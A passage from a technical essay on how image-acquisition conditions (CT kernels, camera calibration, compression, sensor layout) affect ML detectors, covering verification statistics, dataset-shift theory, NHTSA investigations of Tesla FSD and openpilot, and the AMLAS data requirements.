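Neither loss grew in proportion to the compression, so a maker who tests at light and heavy compression can't safely assume that results in between fall on a straight line. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), the newer video format H.265 also harmed detection far more than the older H.264. A limit of use written only as "compressed video" would therefore leave out the format, which affects the result.

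The second study also found that the effect differs between classes of object, which their sizes may explain. When voxels are half a metre across, a pedestrian fills only about four, while a car fills dozens, which preserve some of its shape. Image compression has a similar bias against small objects. JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and a pedestrian seen through the wider lens at 50 metres is 34 pixels tall, or little more than four blocks.

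*OASIS* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its system continuously adjusts the compression using feedback on task performance, and reduced the data about sixfold with less than 1.5% loss of accuracy. This shows that compression designed around the model need not do much harm. As with test results from several scanners, though, the average could hide a much larger loss for one group, such as distant pedestrians.

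### Calibration error

A camera turned slightly sideways misplaces a pedestrian by less than a metre at 50 metres. A camera tilted slightly up or down can cause a larger error, because many systems estimate distance partly from how far below the horizon an object meets the road. With the longer lens and a camera 1.2 metres above the road, a pedestrian's feet at 50 metres appear 48 pixels below the horizon. An uncorrected tilt of half a degree moves them by about 17 pixels, which changes the estimated distance to 37 or 79 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. At 20 metres, the same tilt in the direction that shortens the estimate causes an error of only 2.5 metres.

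Developers have worked for years on making vehicle models handle camera calibration errors. *NCGR* (2026) traces one approach to Lift-Splat-Shoot, a 2020 system whose developers altered the camera positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate errors. Other designs don't use calibration values and instead let the network learn how image positions correspond to positions on the road. *NCGR* reports that these designs are less sensitive to calibration errors, but many are meant for roadside cameras or combinations of different sensors, not for cars whose cameras each drift separately.

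A car can also try to correct its own calibration. *RC-AutoCalib* (2025) tested this with CRN, a detector that combines cameras and radar. CRN was given random wrong values for the sensors' relative positions, and a second network estimated the correct values for each image in the test set of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. CRN's mAP was only 0.27% lower than with the true calibration. The comparison doesn't show how much CRN would have lost without the correction, and the errors were artificial. A badly fitted windscreen may distort a camera's view as well as change its angle, and a new estimate of the camera's position wouldn't remove the distortion.

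This result weakens the case for requiring a perfectly fixed camera. A carmaker could allow a wider range of angles in its acquisition annex if it showed that the correction works throughout that range.

### Moving a detector to another vehicle

Carmakers often want to use one detector in several car models, but a difference in camera height alone can make its distance estimates wrong. Suppose a network has learned to estimate distance from images taken by a camera at 1.2 metres, and the maker installs it in a taller car with the camera at 1.6 metres. The feet of a pedestrian at 50 metres now appear 64 pixels below the horizon. Unless the system corrects for the new height, the network will place the pedestrian at 37.5 metres.

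*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested this kind of transfer with CamShift, a dataset the researchers made in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained current 3D detectors on the camera arrangement of either a subcompact car or an SUV and tested them on the other. Accuracy fell significantly, and the size of the drop depended on the detector's architecture. The simulator let the researchers focus on the camera arrangement, whereas recordings from two real cars would also differ in route, weather and traffic.

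The same researchers then used neural rendering, which generates new views of a recorded scene, to convert the training images to the other car's camera arrangement. This improved all the detectors and closed most of the gap. A maker could therefore adapt an old dataset to a new vehicle, provided it knows both camera arrangements precisely.

*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes how lidar detectors on real vehicles also lose performance when a company moves them between platforms with different lidar layouts. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, who work at the Japanese automated driving software company TIER IV, propose training on data from several platforms and then fine-tuning for each one, or updating only some of the network's layers so that it works better across platforms. Either way, the developer needs to know which platform the detector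 will run on and have data from it.

Changing the lidar usually changes several things at once. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, performed poorly on the nuScenes dataset after being trained on Argoverse 2. The paper attributes this to differences in the two lidars' range, field of view, point density, sensitivity to reflected light and scanning frequency. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the datasets also come from different streets and their creators labelled objects under different rules. A manufacturer that wants to set a limit on point density would need an experiment that changes only density.

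Some of the loss may come from how developers train a model. Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, trained a network to predict, from a single lidar scan, a fuller scene assembled from many scans. With some combinations of datasets, this improved the network's results on new lidars without using any data from them. The network labelled each point rather than drawing boxes around objects, and an improvement in some combinations isn't enough for a maker to claim that a model will work with any lidar.

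### Simulated and real degradation

Most of these experiments rely on artificial changes, which can be too mild or too severe. Darkening a daytime photograph is too mild because it leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged. In the example of the coat and the wall, a pixel with 400 electrons has a signal 20 times its noise. Dividing the finished picture's brightness by ten keeps the ratio at 20, but a real exposure with a tenth of the light collects 40 electrons, and the ratio drops to about 6. A detector could pass a test on darkened photographs and fail at dusk, so real low-light photographs such as those in LOD are better evidence.

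*Data Quality Matters* (2025) compares original camera images with compressed or virtual versions of the same scenes, measuring how much the images differ and how much this affects object detection. Of the image measures tested, LPIPS best predicted the change in the models' results. LPIPS compares two images by a neural network's internal values instead of pixel by pixel. A maker could use it to find simulated images that are too unlike real ones to count as evidence, but would still need to establish how large a difference its own detector tolerates.

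### When several sensors help, and when they fail together

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. A camera loses contrast at night, but a lidar supplies its own light. Although radar has much coarser resolution than either, its longer waves pass through fog that scatters light.

The benefit of adding video to lidar can be modest. In the 2025 teleoperation study, it reduced the loss from lidar compression by 2.8 to 18.6%. If those percentages are shares of the loss, more than 80% of the loss remained.

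Cameras and lidars also share weaknesses, such as fog. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, only about 37% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away reaches a camera directly. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so about 14% of its light gets through. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions, for unrelated reasons. Both then miss the same pedestrian in 0.25% of cases. If fog raises each miss rate to 50% during 1% of driving, joint misses roughly double to 0.5%. Each sensor's own average rises only to about 5.5%, so testing the two sensors separately would barely reveal the change.

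Sensors that share equipment can also fail together. A knock to a roof rack can move every sensor on it, and an overloaded data link can force a car to compress video and lidar at once. Combining sensors also makes the system depend on their alignment. If a camera and a lidar are misaligned by one degree, the lidar points from a pedestrian at 50 metres land about 35 pixels away in the longer lens's image, where the person is only about 20 pixels wide. The fused data then link the person's distance to the colour of the background.

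### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and needs a supervising driver. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar, and it introduced software meant to detect when poor visibility degrades the system and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating that software since October 2024.

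NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne material that obscures the view, such as dust. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

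Tesla began developing an update to the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. The agency believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the nine crashes can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

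The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA examines a suspected defect in more depth before deciding whether to seek a recall. The agency estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage, and is examining six more incidents that may be related.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. The answers would describe much of the range of conditions in which FSD has been tested. NHTSA also cites Tesla's public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is consistent with what the system has demonstrated.

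Several of the agency's questions concern the acquisition chain. Its definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that a car can clear, and the agency notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. It also asks for a technical description of "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation from glare. The name suggests that the model works from raw sensor readings instead of processed images. That could preserve detail that an image signal processor discards, but it couldn't recover light that fog scattered before reaching the lens.

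The agency has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA still calls the failure an "alleged defect" in the July letter, and it has not concluded that an exposure setting, the image processing or the lack of radar caused any of the crashes.

### openpilot and the stopped vehicle

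On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot, the software that runs on comma.ai's windscreen-mounted units. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports from the agency's opening document that the evaluation covers about 30,000 devices. In all five crashes under investigation, a car hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. The crashes killed three people and injured eleven others. The agency has confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early review suggests that the software may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

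According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), comma.ai states that openpilot is designed to limit how hard it can brake, and that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair its cruise control. A car could therefore detect an obstacle and still hit it. The report adds that some of the crashes it covers may have involved modified versions of the software, which anyone can make because openpilot is open source. In one fatal crash in Louisiana, a Toyota running a version called FrogPilot struck a parked police car whose warning lights were on.

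Owners mount comma.ai's unit themselves, which the company estimates takes 15 minutes, so the conditions under which it records images vary from car to car. InsideEVs reports that the unit uses its own three cameras instead of the car's built-in driver-assistance sensors. The company's *Supported Cars* page lists 332 models and the minimum speeds at which functions work on each, but not how well openpilot detects other vehicles from behind each model's windscreen. The CamShift results are a reason to test a detector separately on cars of different shapes, but they don't explain these five crashes. NHTSA has not identified camera position, calibration or image processing as a cause of the crashes.

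## Whether limits can be verified without knowing how the data were acquired

A detection rate averaged over all the car models that comma.ai supports would be of little use to the owner of any one model, because the average could hide poor detection through some windscreens. The same problem affects any product whose maker states limits in terms of patients or roads but does not specify how the machine produces the images. Even so, such a limit can sometimes be verified without knowing the acquisition chain.

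### The argument in symbols

Let w be the state of the world, such as a patient's lungs or a street with a pedestrian, and let a be the acquisition conditions. The model's input is x = g(w, a), where g stands for everything the sensor and its software do. R(w, a) is the expected error, for example the chance of missing a nodule, on images of w taken under conditions a. Over many cases, the product's error rate is

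R = Σ P(w) × P(a | w) × R(w, a),

summed over all w and a. P(w) is how often each state of the world occurs, and P(a | w) is how often the equipment records that state under each set of conditions. The second term depends on w because, for instance, many scanners raise the dose for larger patients.

A limit defined only by patients or roads restricts P(w) but not P(a | w). Two hospitals with identical patients can therefore both meet the limit and have different error rates, unless the model's error is the same for every a.

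Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the same structure. They treat an image as an imperfect measurement of anatomy that nobody observes directly. They call a change in how equipment turns anatomy into images an "acquisition shift", and a change in the patients a "population shift". The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses almost the same formula, x = f(z), and treats acquisition shift as a change in f.

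The formula is uncontroversial, but it matters only where the error varies with the acquisition conditions, a. In pathology, two scanners of the same model gave almost identical results, but AVIEW identified fewer than half as many scans with a risk-dominant nodule when the kernel was sharp.

### One average, many possible hospitals

Suppose a detector finds 94% of nodules on soft-kernel scans and 70% on sharp-kernel scans. These figures are illustrative, and Soliman found no significant effect of the kernel on detection confidence. If 90% of the nodules in the test set come from soft-kernel scans, the maker reports a sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.916. At a hospital where 80% of the nodules come from sharp-kernel scans, the same detector has a sensitivity of 0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.748. Out of 1,000 nodules, it misses 252 there, compared with the 84 implied by the reported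 sensitivity.

If nobody recorded the kernels, the test report cannot reveal this, because very different detectors would have produced the same 0.916.

| Sensitivity, soft kernel | Sensitivity, sharp kernel | Test set (90% soft) | Hospital (20% soft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.916 | 0.748 |
| 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.916 | 0.328 |
| 0.907 | 1.00 | 0.916 | 0.981 |

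Even if the hospital knew that the test set was 90% soft, it could conclude only that its own sensitivity is between 0.33 and 0.98.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) makes the same point with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions.

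The maker of the nodule detector can do the same for each hospital if it knows the kernel of every test scan and the hospital's own mix. The result may still be imprecise. If the sharp-kernel scans contained only 30 nodules and the detector found 21 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its 70% sensitivity on those scans runs from about 51% to 85%. The hospital's expected sensitivity could then be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.87, even if the 0.94 is exact.

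### How many cases a limit needs

Testing every combination of conditions separately would avoid the averaging problem, but the number of cases grows quickly. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for one combination is below 1%, a maker would need 299 cases with no misses. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no miss in n cases would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Quality Digest gives the general formula as n = log(1 − confidence) / log(required success rate), and Process Excellence Network also gives 299.

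Four scanner vendors, three kernels and three dose levels make 36 combinations, so the maker needs 36 × 299 = 10,764 cases, each containing a nodule. If one patient in three has a nodule, as in Fujifilm's test set, and each patient counts once, the maker needs about 32,000 patients.

This is still an underestimate for two reasons. First, the 95% confidence applies to each combination separately. To be 95% confident about all 36 at once, a simple correction raises the number to 655 cases per combination, or 23,580 in total. Second, even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would usually fail the test, because it completes 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time.

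Current nodule detectors miss far more than 1% of nodules, but verifying a more modest claim takes almost as many cases as verifying a 1% miss rate. For example, measuring a detection rate of 78% to within 5 percentage points takes about 260 nodules per combination.

All of these numbers depend on the cases being independent. A camera that films one pedestrian for ten seconds at 30 frames per second collects 300 images, but they are closer to one independent case than to 300. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with correlated test results. It also defines the failure probability relative to an operational profile, the pattern of situations a system encounters in use, so the probability changes if the profile does.

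A maker can test fewer cases if it knows which conditions can be pooled. Under Wiesbrock's "uniformity hypothesis", testers should keep dividing the conditions until all cases within a group are likely to have the same failure rate. If the failure rate doesn't depend on the vendor once kernel and dose are fixed, the 36 combinations shrink to 9 and the cases to 2,691. Soliman provides some evidence for pooling vendors. Switching from a soft to a sharp kernel moved the detector's internal values in nearly the same direction for all four vendors (cosine similarity 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means identical). But similar shifts in internal values don't guarantee similar miss rates.

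If a lower dose can only make detection worse, testing at the lowest dose is enough, which leaves 3 combinations and 897 cases to test. That assumption is plausible for filtered back projection, but less so if the scanner uses a trained denoising network that switches on only at certain doses.

Engineers also use pairwise testing, which covers every pair of settings at least once and would need only 12 of the 36 combinations. Wiesbrock objects that such methods don't account for how often each combination occurs. They can find a combination on which the component performs badly, but the average over 12 equally large groups doesn't describe its performance at any real hospital.

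The maker can also narrow the product's limits. If they allow only one vendor and one kernel, only the three dose levels remain to be tested, which again takes 897 cases. The strict 2020 limits on Siemens's nodule detector also left fewer combinations to test. A carmaker gets the same advantage with almost no extra effort when it installs the same camera with the same settings in every car.

### A strong claim and a weak one

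The formula supports the claim that a test result holds only for the mixture of acquisition conditions tested, and only while the acquisition chain stays the same. It also supports a much stronger claim, that nobody can verify a limit without knowing the chain.

The weak claim follows from the formula, even for a perfect test record. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure probability of a group of situations as 1 ÷ (2 + t) after t tests without a failure, then weights each group by how often it occurs. Suppose a detector finds all 270 nodules on soft-kernel scans and all 30 on sharp-kernel ones. With a 90:10 mix of soft to sharp scans, the estimated miss rate is 0.64%. At the hospital with the 20:80 mix, it is 2.6%, because most scans there are sharp-kernel, and fewer of the test nodules came from such scans.

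Vehicle researchers make similar assumptions. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate reliability within an "operational slice", such as dry urban streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with software version 5.2, and assume that the pattern of situations within the slice is stable. They also found that logs which don't record whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed hazard can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Logs without camera settings could plausibly mislead an assessor in a similar way.

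The best support for the strong claim comes from the theory of dataset shift, meaning differences between the data used in development and the data met in use. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer cannot, in general, determine a model's accuracy in a new setting, even with unlimited labelled data from the old setting and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. The developer also needs assumptions that fix how images relate to correct answers in the new setting.

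For example, suppose 10% of the scans in a test set show a certain kind of bright speck, and every speck is a nodule. At a new hospital, 20% of scans show one. Twice as many patients there may have nodules, or a sharper kernel may exaggerate the edges of blood vessels and create half of the specks. The images could look the same either way, but in the second case half of the detector's marks would be false. Either expert labels or knowledge of the kernel would be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

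Garg and colleagues also developed a method that often works in practice. The developer measures the model's accuracy on labelled test images, for example 91.6%, and finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on the same share of those images. The share of new images above that level is the estimate of accuracy in the new setting. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods across a range of datasets, but the proof implies that the method must fail for some shifts. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) likewise obtains useful bounds only by assuming that the correct answers follow a fairly simple rule.

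These results concern predictions in a setting where no data have been labelled. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows when the old data are enough to classify accurately in a new setting, when unlabelled new data are also needed, and when labelled new data are necessary. A maker that can afford to label data from the new setting can therefore avoid the impossibility result.

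### Trials at the site of use

A hospital could take a random sample of its own scans, have experts mark the nodules, and compare the detector's marks with theirs. The sample would reflect the hospital's actual mix of kernels, doses and slice thicknesses, so it would give a valid estimate of the error rate there even if nobody knew what those settings were. The strong claim that limits can't be verified without knowing how the data were acquired is therefore false for a single site as it currently operates.

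The method also extends to many sites. According to Quality Digest, 59 samples without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 95% of a population conforms. If a maker chose 59 hospitals at random and the detector passed at all of them, the maker could claim with the same confidence that it would pass at at least 95% of hospitals. With 299 nodules at each hospital, this would take 17,641 nodules.

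But the maker could not identify the hospitals in the other 5%, which might share scanner settings. The trial would support the claim "works at most hospitals", but a limit such as "four scanner makers, slices under 3 mm" covers every hospital that meets it. Showing that performance holds throughout those conditions requires knowing which of them the trial included.

A site's own average can also hide poor performance on a group of scans. A hospital could meet a limit of 1% missed nodules even if the detector missed 40% of nodules in the 2% of scans made with one combination of settings.

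A trial result can also go out of date without the hospital noticing, for example after a reconstruction upgrade. Castro and colleagues point out that routine data lack verified labels, which makes performance after deployment hard or impossible to measure. Repeating acceptance tests helps, but each test needs new labels.

A carmaker that locks its cameras and their processing can rely more on such trials, because road tests with one set of cars are then evidence about every car of that model. The maker does not need to understand each step in the supplier's software as long as it can prevent changes. Control over how the images are acquired can thus partly replace knowledge of the process, though the trial still has to include enough drives in poor light.

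### Training a model to cope with any scanner

The argument would not hold if training made the error the same for every a. Domain randomization is the most ambitious attempt to do this. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) explains that developers start from a map of labelled anatomy and give each structure a random brightness. They then add noise, distortions and other artefacts, often much stronger than those of real scanners. Brightness is no longer a reliable clue, so the network has to learn shapes.

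In *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, Hoffmann (2025) reports that domain-randomized networks can accurately process types of MRI image absent from their training. This is good evidence that a developer can build a useful model without knowing every scanner in advance.

The claim that a model is "robust to the scanner" is about acquisition conditions, so to verify it, somebody has to vary those conditions and know that they varied.

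The outcome is also hard to predict. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for outlining structures in scans and scored them by overlap with the correct outline (100 is perfect). One method, GIN, passes training images through random filters. It raised the score from 57.4 to 65.1 on abdominal organs when the type of scan changed, but lowered it from 38.9 to 29.9 on brain tumours when the MRI sequence changed. On prostate scans from other sites, GIN scored 82.1, compared with 83.0 for ordinary training. Diaz and colleagues note that such methods cannot guarantee coverage of unseen conditions.

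They also prove, under stated assumptions, that ignoring everything that varies between scanners lowers the best performance a model can reach, because some of that information helps with the task. This trade-off is not always visible in practice. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) describes a training method that made five models more consistent across scanners and improved their predictions in a task concerning the EGFR gene.

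Pathology models have become more robust, but not fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites Kömen and colleagues' evaluation of 20 foundation models, in which robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, retraining raised every model's score on a robustness index, but the scores levelled off at around 0.9.

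Developers can also try to correct the differences afterwards. A common method, ComBat, estimates how each hospital shifts and scales the model's internal values, then removes that effect. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), ComBat lowered a combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations. In *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026), it reduced the AUC from 0.81 to 0.72. The researchers infer that their model was already robust, but ComBat may also have removed useful information. Developers also cannot use ComBat without a record of which hospital each image came from.

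Training a model can't restore information that the equipment failed to capture. *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured* (2026) examines networks that sharpen images from MRI scanners with very weak magnets, and concludes that each scanner and sequence will have its own upper limit on what a network can recover. So however good the model is, its error can't be the same under all acquisition conditions.

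However, some changes leave the model's output exactly the same, and the strong claim fails for these too. If the software divides every image by its average brightness, doubling all the pixel values does not change the model's input. An engineer can prove this with simple algebra, so the car does not need to record the amplification. The proof does not cover added noise or pixels that have already reached their maximum value.

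### Guarantees and their assumptions

Some statistical guarantees hold for any model and almost any kind of data. The best known comes from conformal prediction, in which the software returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The developer takes calibration cases with known answers, measures how poorly the right answer fits the model's output in each, and finds the level of misfit that about 90% of the cases do not exceed. For a new case, the software includes every answer whose misfit is at or below that level.

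The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, roughly as if they had been shuffled together from one source. A new scanner can break this condition. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes tumour classifiers trained on tissue images from three clinics. The guarantee held for new images from those clinics but failed for images from two others. It held again after recalibration on 1,000 images from the new clinics. Recalibration needed labelled images but not scanner settings, which supports the case for local trials.

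Prediction sets can fall far short of their target on new data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which concerns kidney disease and uses no images, sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 22 to 25% of the time on another hospital's data.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a 90% guarantee that reaches 92% for a large group of patients and 62% for a group that makes up 5%. The small group could also be patients scanned with a sharp kernel. For a yes-or-no question, the software can also meet the guarantee by often answering "either", which doesn't help a doctor.

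*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble those at the new site. In the kernel example, each sharp-kernel case gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 and each soft-kernel case 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22. Because a small share of the cases carries most of the weight, 1,000 calibration cases are only as informative as about 155 equally weighted ones.

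The method requires that the ratio between the old and new mixtures is known and that the same image means the same thing at both sites. The bright specks example violates the second condition. For brain scans from different machines, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends such weights together with separate calibration for each group. Calibrating separately by scanner requires knowing which scanner produced each image.

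Worst-case methods bound the error for every set of data within a chosen distance of the test data. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives such a bound from the model's sensitivity to changes in its input and a maximum distance between old and new data, assuming that the same input keeps the same meaning. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026), which applies the idea to optimisation algorithms, notes that its guarantee covers only data within the chosen distance. A maker therefore has to decide how far a different kernel could move the images, which it can hardly do without examining images made with different kernels.

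Still, knowing the range of conditions is much easier than knowing the state of each image. If the maker tests both kernels separately and claims a sensitivity of at least 0.70, the claim holds for every mixture of the two, as long as patients and other settings stay comparable. The hospital has to use only these two kernels, but it does not have to record which one it used. However, the claim makes the detector look poor to a hospital that uses mostly soft kernels, where it finds more than 90% of nodules.

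### Recovering the conditions from the images

Missing records may not matter if the images reveal how they were produced. Soliman distinguished kernels using only the pixels. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, de Jong and colleagues identified the medical centre with 93 to 99% accuracy from the internal values of nine out of ten pathology models. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) argues that acquisition settings affect MRI images in physically meaningful ways, but that the recorded settings are often incomplete or inconsistent. Comparing images with records could therefore expose errors in the records.

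An imperfect kernel classifier can still be useful. Suppose it identifies each kernel correctly 90% of the time. At the hospital with 80% sharp-kernel scans, it labels 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% as sharp. Anyone who knows the error rates can recover the true share, (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 80%, and can then calculate the expected sensitivity of 0.748 if the maker measured performance for each kernel. The correction assumes that the classifier has the same error rates at the new hospital.

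A maker needs labelled results under the recovered conditions to know how a change in the images affects the error. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), two standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task but could not separate harmless shifts from catastrophic ones.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives the whole operational design domain from data. Each recorded combination of conditions becomes the centre of a region whose weight decreases with distance, and a new combination counts as inside the domain if the combined weight of the overlapping regions is high enough there. Exposure time and camera angle could be dimensions of the domain, but only if someone logged or measured them. The method also needs separate evidence of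 performance, because having data from a condition does not show that a model works in it.

It is impossible to work out from the data alone how they were acquired when two acquisition processes leave the same traces but different errors. This can happen when a denoising network makes a low-dose scan look like a full-dose one.

Recovering the acquisition conditions from the scans is still a way of learning how the data were acquired, so it leaves open whether that knowledge is necessary. It does show that the knowledge need not come from the scanner maker or the file header. A company that cannot obtain reconstruction details could state its limits in terms of measured noise and sharpness. It would need labelled test cases across that range, and would have to exclude scans whose processing makes different acquisition chains look alike.

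## Turning limits of use into requirements on data

A maker can report separate results for soft and sharp kernels only if its test set contains enough scans of both and it knows which are which. This is much easier to arrange before collecting the scans than afterwards. To turn a limit of use into a data specification, the maker lists the conditions that could affect the result, sets a range for each, decides which data to collect and how, checks what the data cover, and records what is missing.

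AMLAS, the University of York guidance in which Hawkins and colleagues use the pedestrian detector as an example, describes most of this work. Developers who follow it derive data requirements from the safety requirements for the learned component. They justify in writing why data that meet the data requirements would be sufficient, then collect the data and check that they do. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach for cars.

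### Conditions and ranges

Suppose the nodule detector's limit is "screening scans from four scanner makers, slices under 3 mm", which is roughly Fujifilm's. The detector's maker starts by listing everything that could change the result, whether or not the limit mentions it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest considering variation among patients or scenes, outside influences such as sensor limitations, and known ways the technology fails. For the detector, the list would include the patient's age, the nodule's size and type, the scanner maker, tube voltage, dose, reconstruction method, kernel, slice thickness and slice spacing. The original limit mentions only the scanner maker and slice thickness.

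Each condition then needs a testable range. The maker can collect scans at both ends of "1.0 to 2.5 mm", but "under 3 mm" has no lower end. For the kernel, the maker needs either a list of each manufacturer's codes or a measured range of sharpness.

Early results can shorten the list. If a company's pilot study showed a drop as large as AVIEW's with sharp kernels, the company could exclude those kernels instead of collecting hundreds of sharp-kernel scans to measure the failure precisely.

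### Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data

AMLAS requires developers to consider four properties of their data. One of these, relevance, is how closely the data match the setting in which people will use the product. In one example, a model will diagnose patients from X-ray images in UK hospitals, so every image must be representative of the machine types used there. This requirement keeps out artefacts from the image processing of machines used only in other countries. A developer who wanted to add American scans to a British product's data would have to explain how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries, and how much those differences matter.

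The X-ray example covers only machine types, but a relevance requirement for the nodule detector must also cover settings such as the kernel.

Completeness means the data cover the whole range of each measurable condition. For a car that drives at all hours, Hawkins and colleagues would ask for images taken in sunlight, under cloud, under street lamps, and by headlight on rural roads.

Accuracy especially concerns the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote. A nodule's measured diameter depends partly on the reconstruction kernel, so the specification should state which reconstruction the radiologists use to measure it.

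Balance is how cases are distributed in a dataset. In the data behind a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male. A dataset can be balanced in one respect and unbalanced in another, for example if half the scans contain nodules but nearly all the scans with nodules come from Siemens scanners. If a test set has equal numbers of scans from each scanner maker, the results for each maker are similarly precise, and a hospital can still weight them by its own mix of scanners.

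AMLAS also separates the data for development and internal testing from the verification data, which the developers never see. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. For the nodule detector, they might look for a large patient scanned at the lowest permitted dose, with a small nodule that straddles two thick slices.

### Collecting one scan in eight versions

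Suppose the maker wants to cover scanners from four manufacturers, soft and medium kernels, filtered back projection and iterative reconstruction, and slice thicknesses of 1.0 and 2.5 mm. There are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 260 nodules per combination, or 8,320 in total. If one patient in three has a single nodule and the rest have none, the maker needs 24,960 patients.

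However, the kernel, the reconstruction method and the slice thickness are applied only after the scanner has taken its raw measurements, so a scanner that offers all these options can reconstruct one scan in all eight versions. The maker then needs only 260 nodules per scanner maker, or 1,040 nodules from 3,120 patients. Using the same patients also makes the comparison between kernels more precise, and radiologists have to label each nodule only once.

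This saving depends on control over data acquisition. Hospitals often keep raw measurements for only days or weeks, so the maker has to arrange the extra versions with them in advance. An ordinary image archive cannot supply them later. The dose is also fixed once the scan is taken, and a lower one can only be simulated by adding artificial noise, so the maker needs a quota of real scans near the lowest permitted dose.

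### Checking coverage and recording gaps

The maker should count nodules in each combination of conditions as well as under each condition separately. If the hospital with the Canon scanner delivered only soft-kernel images, the totals by scanner brand and by kernel could both look adequate, but four of the 32 combinations would be empty. For a road-sign detector, Hawkins and colleagues count 43 kinds of sign under seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations.

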